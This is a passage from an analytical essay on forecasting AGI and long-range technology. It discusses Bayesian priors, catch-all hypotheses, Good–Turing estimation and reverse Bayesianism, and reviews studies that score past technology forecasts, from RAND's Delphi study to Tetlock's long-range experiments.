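| Value of b | Start in 1650 | Start in 1956 | Start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Laplace) | 2.6% | 12% | 27% |
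| 49 (ambitious goals, optimistic) | 2.3% | 7.8% | 12% |
| 169 (mathematical conjectures) | 1.8% | 4.0% | 4.9% |
| 299 (ambitious goals, conservative) | 1.5% | 2.6% | 3.0% |

With Laplace's b, moving the start date changes the answer tenfold, but with b at 299 the answer changes only twofold. This is because someone who always expected AGI to take centuries learns little from a few more decades of failure. The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. When Davidson counted increases in computing power instead of years, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 15%. He settled on 8% overall, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

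All these figures leave out what AI can do, so the formula gives 2.6% however capable the best program of 2026 is. Davidson acknowledges this and notes that such a method has little use when better evidence is available. For example, nobody needs it to forecast the next iPhone's release once Apple has announced the date. In 2021 the evidence he had left out mostly pointed to a longer wait, since the AI of the time was nowhere near AGI. When he assumed that AGI wouldn't arrive by 2025, his estimate for 2036 fell from 8% to 4.6%.

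Today the direct evidence suggests a higher probability than the formula does, and it should count for more. Suppose that progress as fast as AI's up to 2026 is 20 times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as it is if it won't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then multiplies the odds by 20. This raises 2.6% to 35%, and Laplace's 12% to 74%. The factor of 20 is only an illustration, and someone struck by how badly models still do ordinary office work might prefer 3. But disagreement over that factor matters more than disagreement over whether AI research began in 1956.

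### "Something else"

Forecasters can also end their list with a catch-all, "something else", and give it some probability. This works reasonably well for outcomes with a deadline. If a panel gives 10% to "none of these three scenarios", anyone can check at the deadline whether one of the three happened. After enough such lists, forecasters could count how often the outcome was not listed and use that as the base rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives a medical example, in which the catch-all is "some unknown disease" and shrinks whenever doctors discover a new one. A hospital can at least count the patients whose symptoms it never explains.

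The catch-all causes more trouble when it is one of several possible explanations for some evidence. *G.A. Barnard* (2017) reprints a discussion among statisticians, first published in 1962, in which L. J. Savage suggests completing any list of hypotheses with "something else" and giving it a probability, usually a very small one. George Barnard asks how likely a penny is to land heads if "something else" is true. Dennis Lindley, siding with Savage, calls the catch-all's probability ε, the letter mathematicians use for tiny quantities. Barnard replies that ε could be anything up to 1, and that the choice of letter "has an emotional significance".

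*New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives an example that shows why Barnard's question matters. A food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. In a careful kitchen 1% of dishes are infected, and in a careless one 20% are. All five tests come back positive. The chance of five positives is 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion, for a careful kitchen, and 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, for a careless one. If the inspector first thought the two kinds of kitchen equally likely, a careless kitchen is now 3.2 million times as probable as a careful one.

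If the inspector had set aside 1% for "something else", the probability of that catch-all after the tests would depend on how likely five positive results were under it. If they were certain, its probability would rise from 1% to 98%. If they had a 1 in 10,000 chance, it would fall to 0.6%. The inspector eventually realises that the test strips may have been contaminated, which would make every result positive. Before having that idea, the inspector had no way of choosing between 98% and 0.6%.

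In 1970, the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed including a catch-all without assigning it a numerical probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn develop this idea by using one unknown quantity for the catch-all's probability and another for how likely the evidence would be if the catch-all were true. The inspector can still say that a careless kitchen is 3.2 million times as probable as a careful one, but can no longer say how probable a careless kitchen is, which a health department needs to know when deciding whether to close the restaurant.

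AI forecasters are in a similar position when progress speeds up. They can compare the explanations they have, such as more computing power or AI doing some of the research, but they can't say how likely the speed-up would be under an explanation they haven't thought of.

### When the argument is wrong

A forecaster may also have missed a mistake in their own reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the probability of an event, the result is really the probability of the event if the calculation is sound. Let X be the event and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

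P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times larger than the report's own figure. If the catastrophe happened, the likeliest reason would be that the report was wrong.

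The chance of a flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong.

The correction matters most for forecasts close to 0% or 100%. Robert Millikan's 1928 argument implied that atoms would never supply useful energy. Someone who thought the argument had a 10% chance of being wrong, and that atomic power had a 50% chance if it was, should have given atomic power a 5% chance rather than zero. The same doubts lower the panel's 60% forecast for the Millennium problems only to 59% (0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 50%). So the correction works well against overconfident denials and promises, but it barely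 changes most forecasts about AI, which already have middling probabilities.

Ord and colleagues tested their approach on particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One safety study for an American collider estimated the chance of one such disaster at below 2 in a billion per year, partly because cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or other bodies. Five years after the collider started running, two researchers noticed a flaw in this reasoning that the experts had missed. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however many others were destroyed, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers' own calculation, which allowed for this, gave an even lower risk.

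P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails, is the hardest number to estimate. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, when the world had 6.5 billion people. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the argument is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below about 1 in 650. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests a chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 that the safety assessment is in error. If the chance is 1 in 10, the limit falls to about 1 in 650,000. Nobody has a good way to tell whether the true figure is below either limit, because "the argument is wrong somehow" is another catch-all.

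Finding independent arguments for a forecast helps more than refining its estimates. If two unrelated arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. AI forecasts seldom have that advantage, because two extrapolations from different sets of tests can easily rest on the same assumption that good test scores mean useful work.

### Species nobody has caught yet

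There is one situation in which people can estimate the chance of something new from data alone. Alan Turing found the method during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a collector has caught 100 butterflies, and eight of them belong to species that the collector has caught only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next butterfly will belong to a new species is

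(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

which here is 8%. To see why, imagine removing one butterfly from the collection and asking whether its species is still there. For 92 of the butterflies the answer is yes. The other eight would each have been a new species if the collector had caught them last. The method therefore uses species that were nearly missed to estimate how many are still missing.

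The method assumes that each catch is a random draw from the same source. If the collector moves to another island, the 8% no longer applies. Good and George Toulmin extended the method in 1956 to predict how many new species a further sample would contain, but their formula becomes very unstable when the further sample is larger than the original one.

An AI company might use the method on its own records. If it has sorted 10,000 chatbot failures into kinds, and 30 of those kinds have occurred only once, the next failure has about a 0.3% chance of being of a new kind. That estimate holds while the chatbot and its users stay the same, which is perhaps only until the company releases a new model.

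The history of technology doesn't provide a sample comparable to the 100 butterflies. People invent each thing once, so if every invention counts as a separate kind, the method always gives a 100% chance that the next invention will be a new kind, which is trivially true. Someone could use broader kinds, such as "new source of energy", but then the estimate depends on how they sort the inventions. The invention of the transistor also changed which inventions were likely to come next, whereas catching a butterfly doesn't change which species live on the island. The method also doesn't indicate whether a new kind will matter.

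### Adding a possibility to the list

Sooner or later somebody thinks of a possibility that was missing, and forecasters have to make room for it. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this in 2013, which they call reverse Bayesianism. If A and B are two old possibilities that can't both be true, P is the forecaster's probability before the discovery and P⁺ the probability after it, then

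P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

For example, a forecaster might give 30% to slow AI progress, 50% to moderate progress and 20% to rapid progress. Then they think of a fourth scenario, in which governments halt AI development, and give it 10%. Under the rule, the other three shrink in proportion, to 27%, 45% and 18%. Moderate progress is still two and a half times as likely as rapid progress. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new scenario should get.

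Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule often fails, because a new idea can be evidence about the old ones. In one of their examples, you see your partner, who told you they had to work late, entering your best friend's house, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. A friend then suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. This makes an affair less likely compared with an innocent friendship, instead of shrinking all the old possibilities equally. Similarly, special relativity changed what physicists believed about how the speed of light would appear to a moving observer, a question they had considered before the theory existed.

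In the restaurant example, once the inspector thinks of contaminated strips and gives that explanation the same initial probability as each of the other two, it becomes more than 99.9% likely. "Careless kitchen, good strips" is still 3.2 million times as likely as "careful kitchen, good strips", as the rule requires. But results from contaminated strips are no evidence about the kitchen, so the odds that the kitchen is careless fall from 3.2 million to one to roughly even. The rule keeps the ratio between two detailed explanations fixed even when the odds on the question people care about change dramatically.

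Defenders could reply that in such cases the forecaster first adds the new possibility, keeping the ratios between the old possibilities' probabilities, and then learns something from it that changes those ratios. Steele and Stefánsson call this artificial because no new evidence arrives between the two steps. Their objection seems right for AI forecasts. Someone who had never considered that AI might speed up AI research should move probability from slow progress to rapid progress, rather than add the idea as one more scenario and shrink the rest equally. Keeping the ratios is a reasonable default only when the new possibility doesn't affect how likely the old ones are relative to each other.

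### Theories nobody thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford gives a historical reason to expect lists of possibilities to be incomplete. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argues that scientists have repeatedly missed "unconceived alternatives", theories that fitted their evidence as well as their own and that later scientists accepted. Charles Darwin, for instance, explained heredity by supposing that every part of the body sends particles to the reproductive organs. In Stanford's account, Darwin never grasped the alternative that parents and children resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material. If the best scientists of the past kept missing such alternatives, today's are probably missing some too.

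Stanford's argument itself uses past theorists as a reference class. One objection is that science now has far more researchers, who search for alternatives more thoroughly. Stanford has answered that modern funding and peer review may make scientists more cautious about unusual ideas. A forecaster can also object that a missing theory doesn't always spoil a prediction. Astronomers predicted eclipses very well before anyone had conceived of general relativity.

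An estimate can be badly wrong because it leaves out a possibility. The physicist Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old, but it is about 4.5 billion years old. Ord and colleagues attribute the error to radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within and which nobody yet knew about. Geophysicists now think Kelvin's bigger mistake was to assume that slow currents inside the Earth don't carry heat. The engineer John Perry pointed out that weakness in 1895, so at least one other person had thought of the most important possibility Kelvin left out. Asking other people what they would add is an easy way for forecasters to find possibilities they have missed.

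Stanford gives forecasters a good reason to assign some probability to a catch-all for possibilities nobody has thought of, but no way to decide how much or to predict how a surprise would change the outcome. His argument most weakens forecasts that depend on one theory, such as a particular account of how intelligence works. It does less to weaken a forecast that AI will gain some capability if there are several ways that could happen, perhaps including one nobody has thought of.

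### Are the numbers invented?

Critics can fairly say that people make these numbers up. Davidson says he set the weights on his different models by intuition. The chance of disaster if a safety argument fails is a guess, and so is the 10% for a fourth AI scenario. David Deutsch has a stronger objection, and told Walker that theories don't have probabilities. A milder worry is that warnings get lost. In the 1962 discussion, when Lindley insisted that all probabilities depend on assumptions, the statistician E. S. Pearson suggested that people know this when they begin but forget it when they reach the answer. Someone summarizing Davidson's range of 1% to 18%, for example, could easily report only "8%".

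But anyone who acts on a forecast still relies on some probability for unforeseen possibilities, even if the forecaster refuses to give one. If an author's three scenarios have probabilities that add up to 100%, everything else is left with 0%, which is a more extreme estimate than most made-up numbers, even if the author didn't mean to rule everything else out.

People's choices imply probabilities too. Steele and Stefánsson discuss a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles high into the atmosphere. No one has tried this on anything like the necessary scale, so it may have side effects nobody has listed. Suppose that the outcomes officials can list are worth an average gain of 10 units, while an unlisted disaster would mean a loss of 1,000. Going ahead breaks even when the chance of such a disaster is 10/1,010, or about 1%. Officials who weigh outcomes by their probabilities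 are therefore treating the chance as lower than that if they go ahead and higher if they hold back, even if they have declined to estimate it.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar argument about the risk of an AI disaster, comparing it with the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned of danger before the launch, but NASA had only rough expert judgements to go on, not large statistical trials. Doing nothing about those judgements was also a choice. NASA launched, and the shuttle broke apart, killing the crew.

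This reply is strong, but it has limits. The officials' decision implies only that they put the chance above or below 1%, not whether they think it is 2% or 40%. People can also choose by rules that use no probabilities, such as avoiding the worst outcome they can think of. And even if everyone does rely on some number, that number may not be a good one.

Only a record of results could show whether a forecasting method's probabilities are accurate. Davidson suggested testing his method by listing the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, applying the method to them, and checking whether the probabilities matched what happened.

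## How accurate have technology forecasts of ten years or more been?

Several researchers have counted how many old long-range forecasts came true. Their answers range from 3% to 89%, and much of that range comes from differences in how they counted rather than in how good the forecasters were.

In 1964 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation set up to advise the US Air Force, published a famous set of forecasts for the next 50 years that is almost impossible to score for accuracy. RAND collected the forecasts by its Delphi method. As the US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) describes it, the organisers of a Delphi study send experts a questionnaire, then send back an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and the experts can change their own. After a few rounds, the median answer becomes the group's forecast. Anonymity keeps one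 forceful person from swaying the others.

RAND asked its experts which breakthroughs were both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years, a question that invites wishful answers. The experts were clearly wrong to expect that people would have landed on Mars by 2000 and that the world's population would be below 6 billion that year, since it had passed 6 billion in 1999. Whether some other forecasts were right depends on how their terms are interpreted. The experts expected a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Open Philanthropy points out that the internet made this true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users. The experts also expected "reliable" weather forecasts by 1988 without specifying how accurate those forecasts had to be.

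Another Delphi study dates from 1969. Years later, Kreling went back to its contributors in *Should we trust the oracle?* and found that the forecasts had been over-optimistic and that many contributors had lost faith in the whole project.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good prediction that had come true, a 3 "not yet", a 4 "just wrong", and a 5 "What were they thinking?" A forecast counted as right if its average rating was 2 or lower. Taken literally, this rule is strict, since a forecast with seven ratings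 of 2 and one of 3 averages 2.125 and fails.

Muehlhauser (2017), who reviewed the exercise for Open Philanthropy, reports that about 45 of the 100 forecasts were right. The experts gave their highest ratings to forecasts such as cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. Human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the lowest rated. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, compared with fewer than about half in every other field.

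Albright suggests that Kahn and Wiener forecast computing well because computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967. If so, much of their success came from extrapolating a trend, and they had no such trend for hibernation.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the claims on the list. Muehlhauser concedes that this sentence is ambiguous, but he finds more evidence of their confidence in the book. Kahn and Wiener added 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. This gives odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. The 100 main forecasts were supposed to be more likely than these, so Kahn and Wiener must have put them above 83%.

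Suppose they gave each one 90%. Their Brier score would then be

0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45

Assigning a 50% probability to every forecast would have given a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. With hindsight, assigning 80% to the forecasts about computing and communication would have scored 0.16 on those, and assigning 40% to the others would have scored about 0.24. The forecasters had some useful knowledge about which innovations would arrive, but their forecasts didn't show it because they expressed near-certainty about all 100.

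### Whether and when

Two later studies seem to contradict each other. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that about 38–39% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, against 14% of those looking 11 years or more ahead. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assessed forecasts looking 20–30 years ahead and put their accuracy at 76%.

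Kott and Perconti collected 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a thriller by an army intelligence officer. They left out statements that were too vague and removed caveats, so a forecast that a technology was possible by 2020 became a forecast that it "will be available by 2020". Ten senior scientists working for the US Army then rated the statements they felt qualified to judge, from 0 for false to 1 for true, with partial credit in between. A technology counted as available if any developed country had built and tested a complete system by 2020, if anyone was selling one, or if an army was using one, even experimentally.

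Fye and colleagues instead scored forecasts by date. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the year it named. A forecast made in 1995 about 2020 has a horizon of 25 years and a tolerance of seven and a half, so the event had to happen between mid-2012 and mid-2027. The table applies both rules to that forecast.

| When the technology arrives | Scored by date (Fye) | Scored by existence in 2020 (Kott and Perconti) |
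|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Wrong | Right |
| 2016 | Right | Right |
| 2024 | Right | Wrong |
| Never | Wrong | Wrong |

The two rules differ most on technologies that arrive early. If someone forecast in 1995 that armies would have a certain missile by 2020, and it entered service in 2005, the forecast was right about whether the missile would arrive but wrong about when. Whether a technology will arrive may matter more to a general deciding what research to fund, while an investor who has to borrow money until the product sells needs to know when.

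Scoring forecasts by whether the technology exists also gives credit for predicting things that nearly existed already. One of the 81 statements was that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors. The V-22 Osprey, a military transport with tilting rotors, first flew in 1989, two years before the earliest of the five sources appeared, and most of the experts gave that statement half marks. Kott and Perconti note that a major weapon often takes about two decades to get from concept to service, so much of the equipment of 2020 was probably already being designed in the 1990s. A fair baseline would be to predict that every project then in development would succeed, but nobody has calculated how accurate that prediction would have been.

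Fye and colleagues found the same difference in their data between predicting whether something will happen and predicting when. Numerical extrapolations were best at predicting dates, while forecasts that relied on experts had the most events that eventually happened. Predicted dates were as likely to be too early as too late, so forecasters can't correct them by adding a few years. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) revisits the 2012 Pentagon report behind this work but tests no newer forecasts. It stresses the report's warning against forecasts without dates, measurements or testable events.

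The forecasting project TechCast reports more encouraging results on dates. It predicts when technologies will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries, and its reported errors on ten-year forecasts average three years in one direction and one year in the other. A three-year error on a ten-year forecast would just pass Fye's test, but because these are averages, many individual forecasts may still have failed it. The head of the project also published the figures himself.

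In three studies, forecasts about information technology were more accurate than those about most other technology. Albright found this for computers, and Fye and colleagues found it for computers and robots but couldn't explain it. Kott and Perconti's 38 statements about sensors, communications, command systems and electronic warfare had an average accuracy score of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for the 43 about weapons, armour and vehicles. If the two groups were equally easy to forecast, a gap that large would appear by chance between 0.4% and 3.5% of the time, depending on whether a half-right forecast counts as right.

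The list makes weapons look slightly harder to forecast than they are because it includes conflicting forecasts. In the worst category, weapons fired at visible targets, which averaged only 0.50, two of the five sources forecast that aircraft would carry lasers able to shoot down other aircraft, while a third forecast that no aircraft or ground vehicle would carry laser weapons. The category has a similar pair about electromagnetic guns. At most one forecast in each pair could be right. But removing all four statements would raise the average for physical technologies to 0.72 at most, so the gap remains.

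Kott and Perconti also describe a study of mental health care forecasts from 1981. Researchers put together 18 scenarios, and the forecast was that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) found that 13 of the 18 forecasts (72%) were right. Tossing a coin for each scenario would give nine right answers on average, and 13 or more about 5% of the time. The forecasters probably had some skill, but it's hard to tell how much from 18 forecasts.

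### Three science fiction writers

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the predictions that Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein had made outside their fiction. He chose people who were famous for something other than forecasting to try to avoid two problems. Forecasters who publish lists of predictions for a living may not be typical, and researchers may be tempted to study the ones whose predictions turned out well.

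Arb reviewed 475 articles, books and interviews, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction. It marked each prediction as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually assumed the same time horizon as in that writer's dated predictions. The predictions were also hard to interpret. Gavin Leech of Arb recalls that he often smirked at a claim from the 1950s, then realised it had come true under another name.

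The table uses the counts for predictions of 30 years or more from Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. The last column treats every ambiguous case or near miss as wrong.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving those out | Share right, counting those as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
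| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky thinks Asimov's record is impressive because many of his predictions were detailed and far from obvious. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 people would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. He also expected vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Arb rated each prediction's difficulty, and on the difficult ones Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Clarke 14 of 24. Heinlein got only 1 of 17, so nearly all of his correct predictions were easy ones.

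Arb separated predictions about what technology would be able to do from predictions about its effects on the economy or culture. All three writers did better on the first kind, a result Karnofsky doesn't dwell on. Together, the three got 110 of 216 predictions about capabilities right (51%), but only 61 of 173 predictions about effects (35%).

Karnofsky judges that the three did about as well as one would expect from thoughtful people making casual guesses. He adds that overconfidence is a different failing from having nothing interesting and true to say about the future. Kahn and Wiener, for example, said they were about 90% confident and were right 45% of the time. He concludes that today's forecasts of advanced AI, which people have made much more carefully, deserve to be taken seriously even if they are only as good as Asimov's.

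A review published the same year by the programmer Dan Luu was much harsher. Luu took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions strictly as written. He found only four of Ray Kurzweil's 59 predictions right, or 7%, whereas Kurzweil's admirers had claimed a success rate of 86% for the same list. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%.

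Luu accuses Karnofsky of "rounding up" by leaving near misses out of the count, which raises the score compared with counting them as misses. Arb also marked as right some statements that Luu wouldn't have accepted as predictions, such as a claim that something "may well" happen. These criticisms are fair, but even in the last column of the table, the science fiction writers do at least four times as well as Kurzweil, and Luu agrees that they would still be clearly ahead.

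Luu's numbers have weaknesses too. Only one person marked the predictions, and the Kurzweil list came from Wikipedia's summary rather than Kurzweil's own text. Luu also names people with good records, including the programmer Steve Yegge, whose predictions, mostly for the following five to ten years, were about 50% right. Luu attributes their success to a detailed understanding of their subjects, while the futurists knew theirs only well enough for a conversation at a party. That is plausible, but Luu picked these people from memory, knowing that they had done well, so the sample can't establish it.

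Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019 failed far more often than they succeeded, though the success rate is disputed. Volunteers rated 105 of them on a scale from 1 for true to 5 for false. If every vote counts separately, 12% of the votes were "true" and 52% were "false". If the votes on each prediction are averaged first, only three predictions, or 3%, come out closest to "true", while 32 average 4.5 or worse. Luu prefers the second method because raters chose which predictions to skip. But averaging pulls scores towards the middle, since one dissenting vote can prevent a perfect score, so 3% is probably too low. Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, also made in 1999, were split about evenly between true and false.

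Language models may make this kind of scoring faster. In early 2025, Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* used OpenAI models to find and score the predictions in one newspaper article by Asimov, in which Arb had found 14. The models found 15, ten of which matched Arb's, and gave seven of those ten the same score. The scoring took minutes rather than weeks, though the test covered only one article and agreeing with Arb doesn't prove the scores right.

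### Forecasts with probabilities attached

None of the lists so far gave a probability for each forecast, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts that included one. In 1988 and 1997, he asked specialists and generalists in world politics how likely it was that particular countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that their borders would change, within 5, 10 or 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored the answers after the 25-year periods had ended.

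One measure of the forecasts' accuracy is the AUC, or "area under the curve". For nuclear weapons, it is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen country that acquired them than to a randomly chosen country that did not. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. On the 25-year questions about nuclear weapons, the specialists scored 0.97 and the generalists 0.89. Border changes were harder to predict. The AUC was 0.86 for forecasts only five years ahead, and the specialists did no better than the generalists.

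These scores are very high for 25-year forecasts, and they seem to conflict with Tetlock's earlier work. In 2015 he wrote that the accuracy of the experts in this project fell towards chance about five years out. But hardly any of the ten-year forecasts had come due when he did that analysis, and his questions had included faster-moving matters such as elections and economic growth. The new analysis covers only two topics, both slow to change, as the commentary *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* points out. Tetlock and colleagues replied in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* that the scores probably reflect a mixture of easy questions and unusually good forecasters.

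The AUC also measures only how well a forecaster ranks countries. A forecaster who gave 20% to every future nuclear power and 10% to every other country would score a perfect 1, even if both numbers were far too high or too low. Ranking Pakistan above Luxembourg in 1988 also took little expertise. The specialists' lead over the generalists is better evidence of skill, because both groups answered the same questions. On nuclear weapons, that lead grew as the forecast horizon lengthened.

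In 2001, Shekelle and Goldman asked two panels of doctors and medical researchers for 20-year forecasts with probabilities, one panel on Alzheimer's disease and the other on heart disease. New panels, which included some of the original members, judged the results 16 or 17 years later (Shekelle and Goldman, *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, 2018). They found 15 of the 17 forecasts close to correct or at least right in direction, and gave the two sets a B+ and a B.

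The judges marked the Alzheimer's panel's forecasts generously. The panel had given each of five innovations a 30% or 40% chance of being in widespread use by 2021. The judges expected none of them to reach widespread use by then, yet called four of the forecasts close to correct and the fifth right in direction. The five forecasts have a Brier score of 0.13, while a forecast that nothing would change would have scored a perfect zero.

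The heart panel's forecasts show better evidence of skill. Around 2000, many cardiologists were enthusiastic about two new ways of getting blood to a starved heart, by growing new blood vessels and by making small channels in the heart muscle. The panel gave the first a 10% chance of replacing existing operations and the second at most a 5% chance of wide use, and neither caught on. Its worst forecast was a 100% chance that magnetic resonance scans would replace the standard X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, which requires a tube inside the patient. By 2018 some leading hospitals had begun to replace that examination with a different kind of scan, so the panel had correctly forecast the function but not the principle, to use the terms of the radar example.

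### Seven reasons for caution

Open Philanthropy wanted to know how far to trust long-range forecasts when deciding what to fund. In 2019, its researcher Luke Muehlhauser looked for good records of past forecasts and was disappointed by what he found. He identified seven problems that make it hard to learn much from these records. The table lists each problem with the studies that come closest to avoiding it.

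| Problem | Studies that mostly or partly avoid it |
|---|---|
| The forecasts are vague | Tetlock; Kott and Perconti partly, by leaving out the vaguest |
| Nobody has reliable data to check them against | Tetlock |
| The forecasters did not say how confident they were | Tetlock; Shekelle and Goldman |
| No baseline exists for comparison | Tetlock; the 18 mental-health scenarios |
| The forecasters had little reason to try hard | Tetlock, partly |
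| Nobody can tell what made some forecasts better than others | None |
| The old forecasts may be unlike the ones people need now | None |

Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. Two sources gave substantially different figures for the true number, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

On incentives, Muehlhauser found no sign that the people behind the most famous forecasting exercises had ever checked their own results. A few researchers have checked theirs. In 1987, Frederick Parente polled 50 licensed professionals about 31 possible developments in cognitive rehabilitation, which helps people recover mental abilities after a brain injury. Finley and Parente (2019) checked those forecasts in *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy*. Tetlock's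 forecasters knew that they would be scored, but also that their scores would be anonymous.

The lack of baselines seems the most damaging problem in judging whether long-range forecasts show skill. For example, a 1972 forecast put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million in 2000, about 10 higher than the true figure. The concentration in 1972 was about 327 and had risen by roughly nine in the previous decade. A forecast of no change would therefore have been about 43 too low, and one that continued the trend about 17 too low, so the actual forecast beat both baselines. One such success proves little, but a hundred such comparisons would show whether forecasters do better than simple baselines, which a hit rate can't show.

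Nobody has yet reliably measured the accuracy of long-range technology forecasts on a large scale. Fye and colleagues compared the forecasts they studied with random ones, but Muehlhauser found the comparison unconvincing. Open Philanthropy then paid for a follow-up, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), but decided that it didn't justify major conclusions either. One reason was that the study treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, which led to some strange verdicts.

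The sixth problem affects the often-repeated finding that quantitative methods beat expert opinion. Forecasters use quantitative methods where they have good data, and quantities with good data may be easier to forecast. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to assign methods to questions at random and wait ten years or more.

Tetlock's questions had clear answers and usually enough history to give a base rate. Open Philanthropy wrote many of its forecasts quickly and loosely, and they were often about things that had never happened. Forecasts of what AI will do by 2040 have the same difficulty.

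### What the forecasters missed

Every percentage so far answers the question of how many forecasts came true. A different question is how many of the important developments anyone had forecast:

accuracy = forecasts that came true / all forecasts made

coverage = important developments that were forecast / all important developments

A person who makes one safe forecast has an accuracy of 100% but near-zero coverage, which is the share of actual developments that were forecast. Only coverage accounts for developments nobody thought of, because accuracy is calculated only from the forecasts that were made. Kott and Perconti call the lack of a coverage measure perhaps the most profound limitation of their work, and say that it is common in the field. They add that failing to foresee an enemy's new weapon is just as serious as forecasting one that never arrives.

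Shekelle and Goldman also looked for omissions. For Alzheimer's disease, the judges agreed that the 2001 panel had missed one important innovation, brain scans that reveal the proteins associated with the disease. This was the only breakthrough that arrived, yet all five forecasts had been judged accurate. A panel can therefore earn a B+ without predicting any of the breakthroughs that occur.

The heart panel missed two innovations: replacing a heart valve through a thin tube instead of by open surgery, and a kind of pacemaker that makes the two sides of the heart beat together. Three of the five innovations it had rated at least 50% likely arrived fully or in part. The number of misses depends on the voting rule, however. Members of the new panel proposed 11 missed innovations, but each counted only if two-thirds of the members agreed. Drug-coated stents and a new class of blood thinners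 came close to that threshold.

*MIT Technology Review* chose ten technologies in 2001 and ten in each year from 2003 to 2005 that it said would "soon have a profound impact on the economy". In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, Funk (2017) checked how large the market for each had become by about 2015. Seven of the 40 were too vague to check. Of the other 33, only four (data mining, smart power grids, biometrics and distributed storage) had annual sales above $10 billion, an accuracy of 12%.

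Funk then looked for technologies that had passed $10 billion without appearing on the magazine's lists, and found eight: smartphones, cloud computing, the internet of things, tablet computers, social networking, financial technology, e-books and wearable computers. Together they had sales of about $837 billion, nearly half from smartphones. The magazine had therefore named at most four of 12 large new markets. The true share may be lower, since Funk didn't try to find every omission.

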